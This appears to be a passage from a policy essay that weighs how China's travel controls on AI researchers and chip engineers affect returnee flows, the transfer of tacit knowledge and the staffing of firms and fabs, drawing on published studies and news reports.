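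The available counts of returning scientists give a baseline from before the rule. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars. The study counted ethnically Chinese authors as returnees if their affiliation moved from abroad to China. The yearly number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

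Top AI researchers were less eager to go back. Carnegie Endowment (2025) updated an earlier database of 675 leading AI researchers to see whether those of Chinese origin were leaving the United States. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

China was gaining returnees in science as a whole, but it had regained only about a tenth of this elite AI group in six years. When so few people return, even a small deterrent could matter. If the controls deterred three of ten people who would otherwise have returned over six years, China would lose nearly a third of its gain, though the change would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance.

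Some scientists have returned since the approval rule became public. Times Higher Education counts more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists who left American posts for jobs in China in the first eight months of 2026. Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control, took a chair at Zhejiang University. The experts quoted in the article discuss salaries, research budgets, racism and bureaucracy, but none mentions travel restrictions. Some of these scientists may have accepted their jobs before May, and a university professor may not expect to be put on the list.

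China also wants scientists who have no family ties there. It has introduced a visa for them and offers generous grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way. The new rule can't explain this ratio, which describes 2025, but the ratio does show that China depends on home-grown and returning talent because it has few foreigners to replace them.

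### What happened when Washington made scientists feel unwelcome

The United States has also treated scientists as a security risk. In 2018 the Trump administration launched the China Initiative, which led to widespread investigations of academics of Chinese descent. According to Times Higher Education, Chinese scholars began leaving the United States at a faster rate that year.

The comparison suggests that official suspicion can lead researchers who have done nothing wrong to leave a country. The size of the effect is uncertain, because returns to China had been speeding up since the 2010s and Chinese research budgets were growing at the same time. The Carnegie figures limit how large the effect could have been among leading AI researchers, since 87 of the 100 stayed through the following years. But the count includes only people who were in the country in 2019, so it misses anyone who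 left in 2018.

American investigations and Chinese travel controls also have opposite effects on emigration. A frightened professor in Ohio could take a job in Hangzhou, and her move would appear in the statistics. An equally frightened Chinese engineer without a passport would be counted as retained. Low emigration under exit controls therefore does not prove that morale is good.

### The work of those who stay

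Travel controls can make engineers less productive by cutting them off from people with knowledge that nobody has written down. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Times Higher Education that researchers who move take this tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by Li of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, predicts that tacit knowledge will stop moving between countries as students and mid-career engineers move less, even if famous researchers and founders keep moving.

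The Chinese list seems likely to produce nearly the opposite split, at least among people already in China. Agencies single out prominent founders and leading researchers, so a mid-career engineer may be free to attend a conference that her boss has to miss.

*China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions, estimates that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% gain in research quality among Chinese scientists there who had never written a paper with a returnee or a foreign colleague. The relationship was weaker across all local scientists.

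This is a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how strong each institution already was, but whatever is improving a department may also attract returnees. Even if returnees caused the gain, it doesn't show how much harm a travel rule does, because a returnee barred from travelling abroad can still teach her colleagues what she learned there. The benefit would fade slowly as her knowledge went out of date, and faster if fewer people returned to China after her.

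The Soviet Union lost the work of scientists it refused to let emigrate mostly because institutes punished them for applying to leave, not because the border was closed. A Chinese AI engineer who can't take a holiday in Thailand still has her job, with the same computers and colleagues.

DeepSeek released V3.2 and V4 after the restrictions. This is rough evidence that morale there had not collapsed, because if it had, the company would be very unlikely to have produced two major models in that time. The median number of citations for its authors also rose, from 249 to 681, but citations are a poor measure of current output because they mostly reflect earlier work, including the papers of early 2025.

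The controls could hurt companies with business abroad more directly. Yen notes that Chinese investment rules in force since July 2026 restrict firms from sending technical staff abroad, or guiding and training people there, if this involves technology that China bans from export. A Chinese firm with an engineering office in Singapore may have to manage without visits from the people who designed its product.

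### Why the costs may be small

Many of the engineers under these controls probably never planned to emigrate. More than half of DeepSeek's authors with known careers have only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. About a quarter of the authors in the 2025 study had spent time at an American institution, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* exaggerates when it says that people "entirely educated in China" built the company's famous model. But ten of the core team of 31 had never worked or studied outside China, and losing the option of a career abroad might matter little to them.

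AI work in China has also become more attractive. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that five or ten years ago researchers had to go to the United States to do the best AI work, but by 2025 China had plenty of such jobs. Chinese companies including Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to recruit graduates of American universities. A doctoral student in Texas estimated that 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed in the United States and 30% went back. This is one person's impression, but it is close to what one might expect of a younger group than Carnegie's.

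Higher pay in the United States gives engineers a reason to leave. Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large as those at China's big technology firms, according to Times Higher Education. Tom's Hardware mentions $100 million bonuses from Meta and a founder who claimed to have received a four-year, $1.25 billion offer from the company. Very few people get such offers, but those who do are the people officials are most likely to put on a list.

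For everyone else, the United States has become harder to enter. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that Chinese researchers in science and engineering face shorter visas and more refusals. It also describes a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which American employers use to hire foreign specialists, and expects start-ups and universities to find the fee especially hard to pay. American policy therefore reduces the harm China's controls do to its own programs, because engineers give up less by accepting the controls if a job abroad was already out of reach.

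Status may help too. Engineers may be proud that the state considers them important enough to restrict, or may get better pay and housing in return. Some may accept the rules willingly out of patriotism, as people probably did at the Qinghai weapons base. None of the studies above measures either motive, and people under surveillance have good reason to sound patriotic when asked.

These arguments are convincing about emigration, but they also weaken the case for the controls. If nearly everyone would stay anyway, holding their passports retains hardly anyone. And people who would never emigrate may still want to visit a sister in Sydney or take their children to Japan. The controls burden them every year while doing nothing to keep them in the industry.

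### Why returnees may bear most of the cost

Engineers who have lived abroad lose the most from the controls. They are more likely to have friends, property or grown-up children in another country, and foreign employers already know their work. In the 2025 study, six of the 49 DeepSeek authors with American experience had moved back and forth between China and the United States more than once. Having to get approval to travel makes that kind of career very difficult.

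Those 49 authors also tend to be unusually productive, averaging 2,168 citations each, against just over 1,000 for all the authors with data. Carnegie's researchers described the ten who returned to China as "very high impact." Citations partly reflect career length, and time in America may not have caused the difference, but a company that lost these people would lose some of its best-known staff.

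The gap could be wider for a fab, because running chip machines depends heavily on experience. These figures cover AI researchers and academics, and no comparable count exists for process engineers or lithography specialists. The Shenzhen laboratory's reliance on ASML veterans, and the bonuses offered to such people, suggest that a few dozen of them can matter more than thousands of other staff.

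A hypothetical fab needs 3,000 workers, 60 of whom must have run advanced machines abroad. If controls deter one in ten of the home-trained applicants, managers can hire the next people on the list. But deterring half of the 60 would leave the fab only 1% short of staff, and it could still open years late or waste much of what it makes.

Managers could exempt the returnees from the strictest rules, but a security officer would want to restrict their travel before anyone else's, because an engineer who spent 20 years in Veldhoven has more foreign contacts than any of her colleagues.
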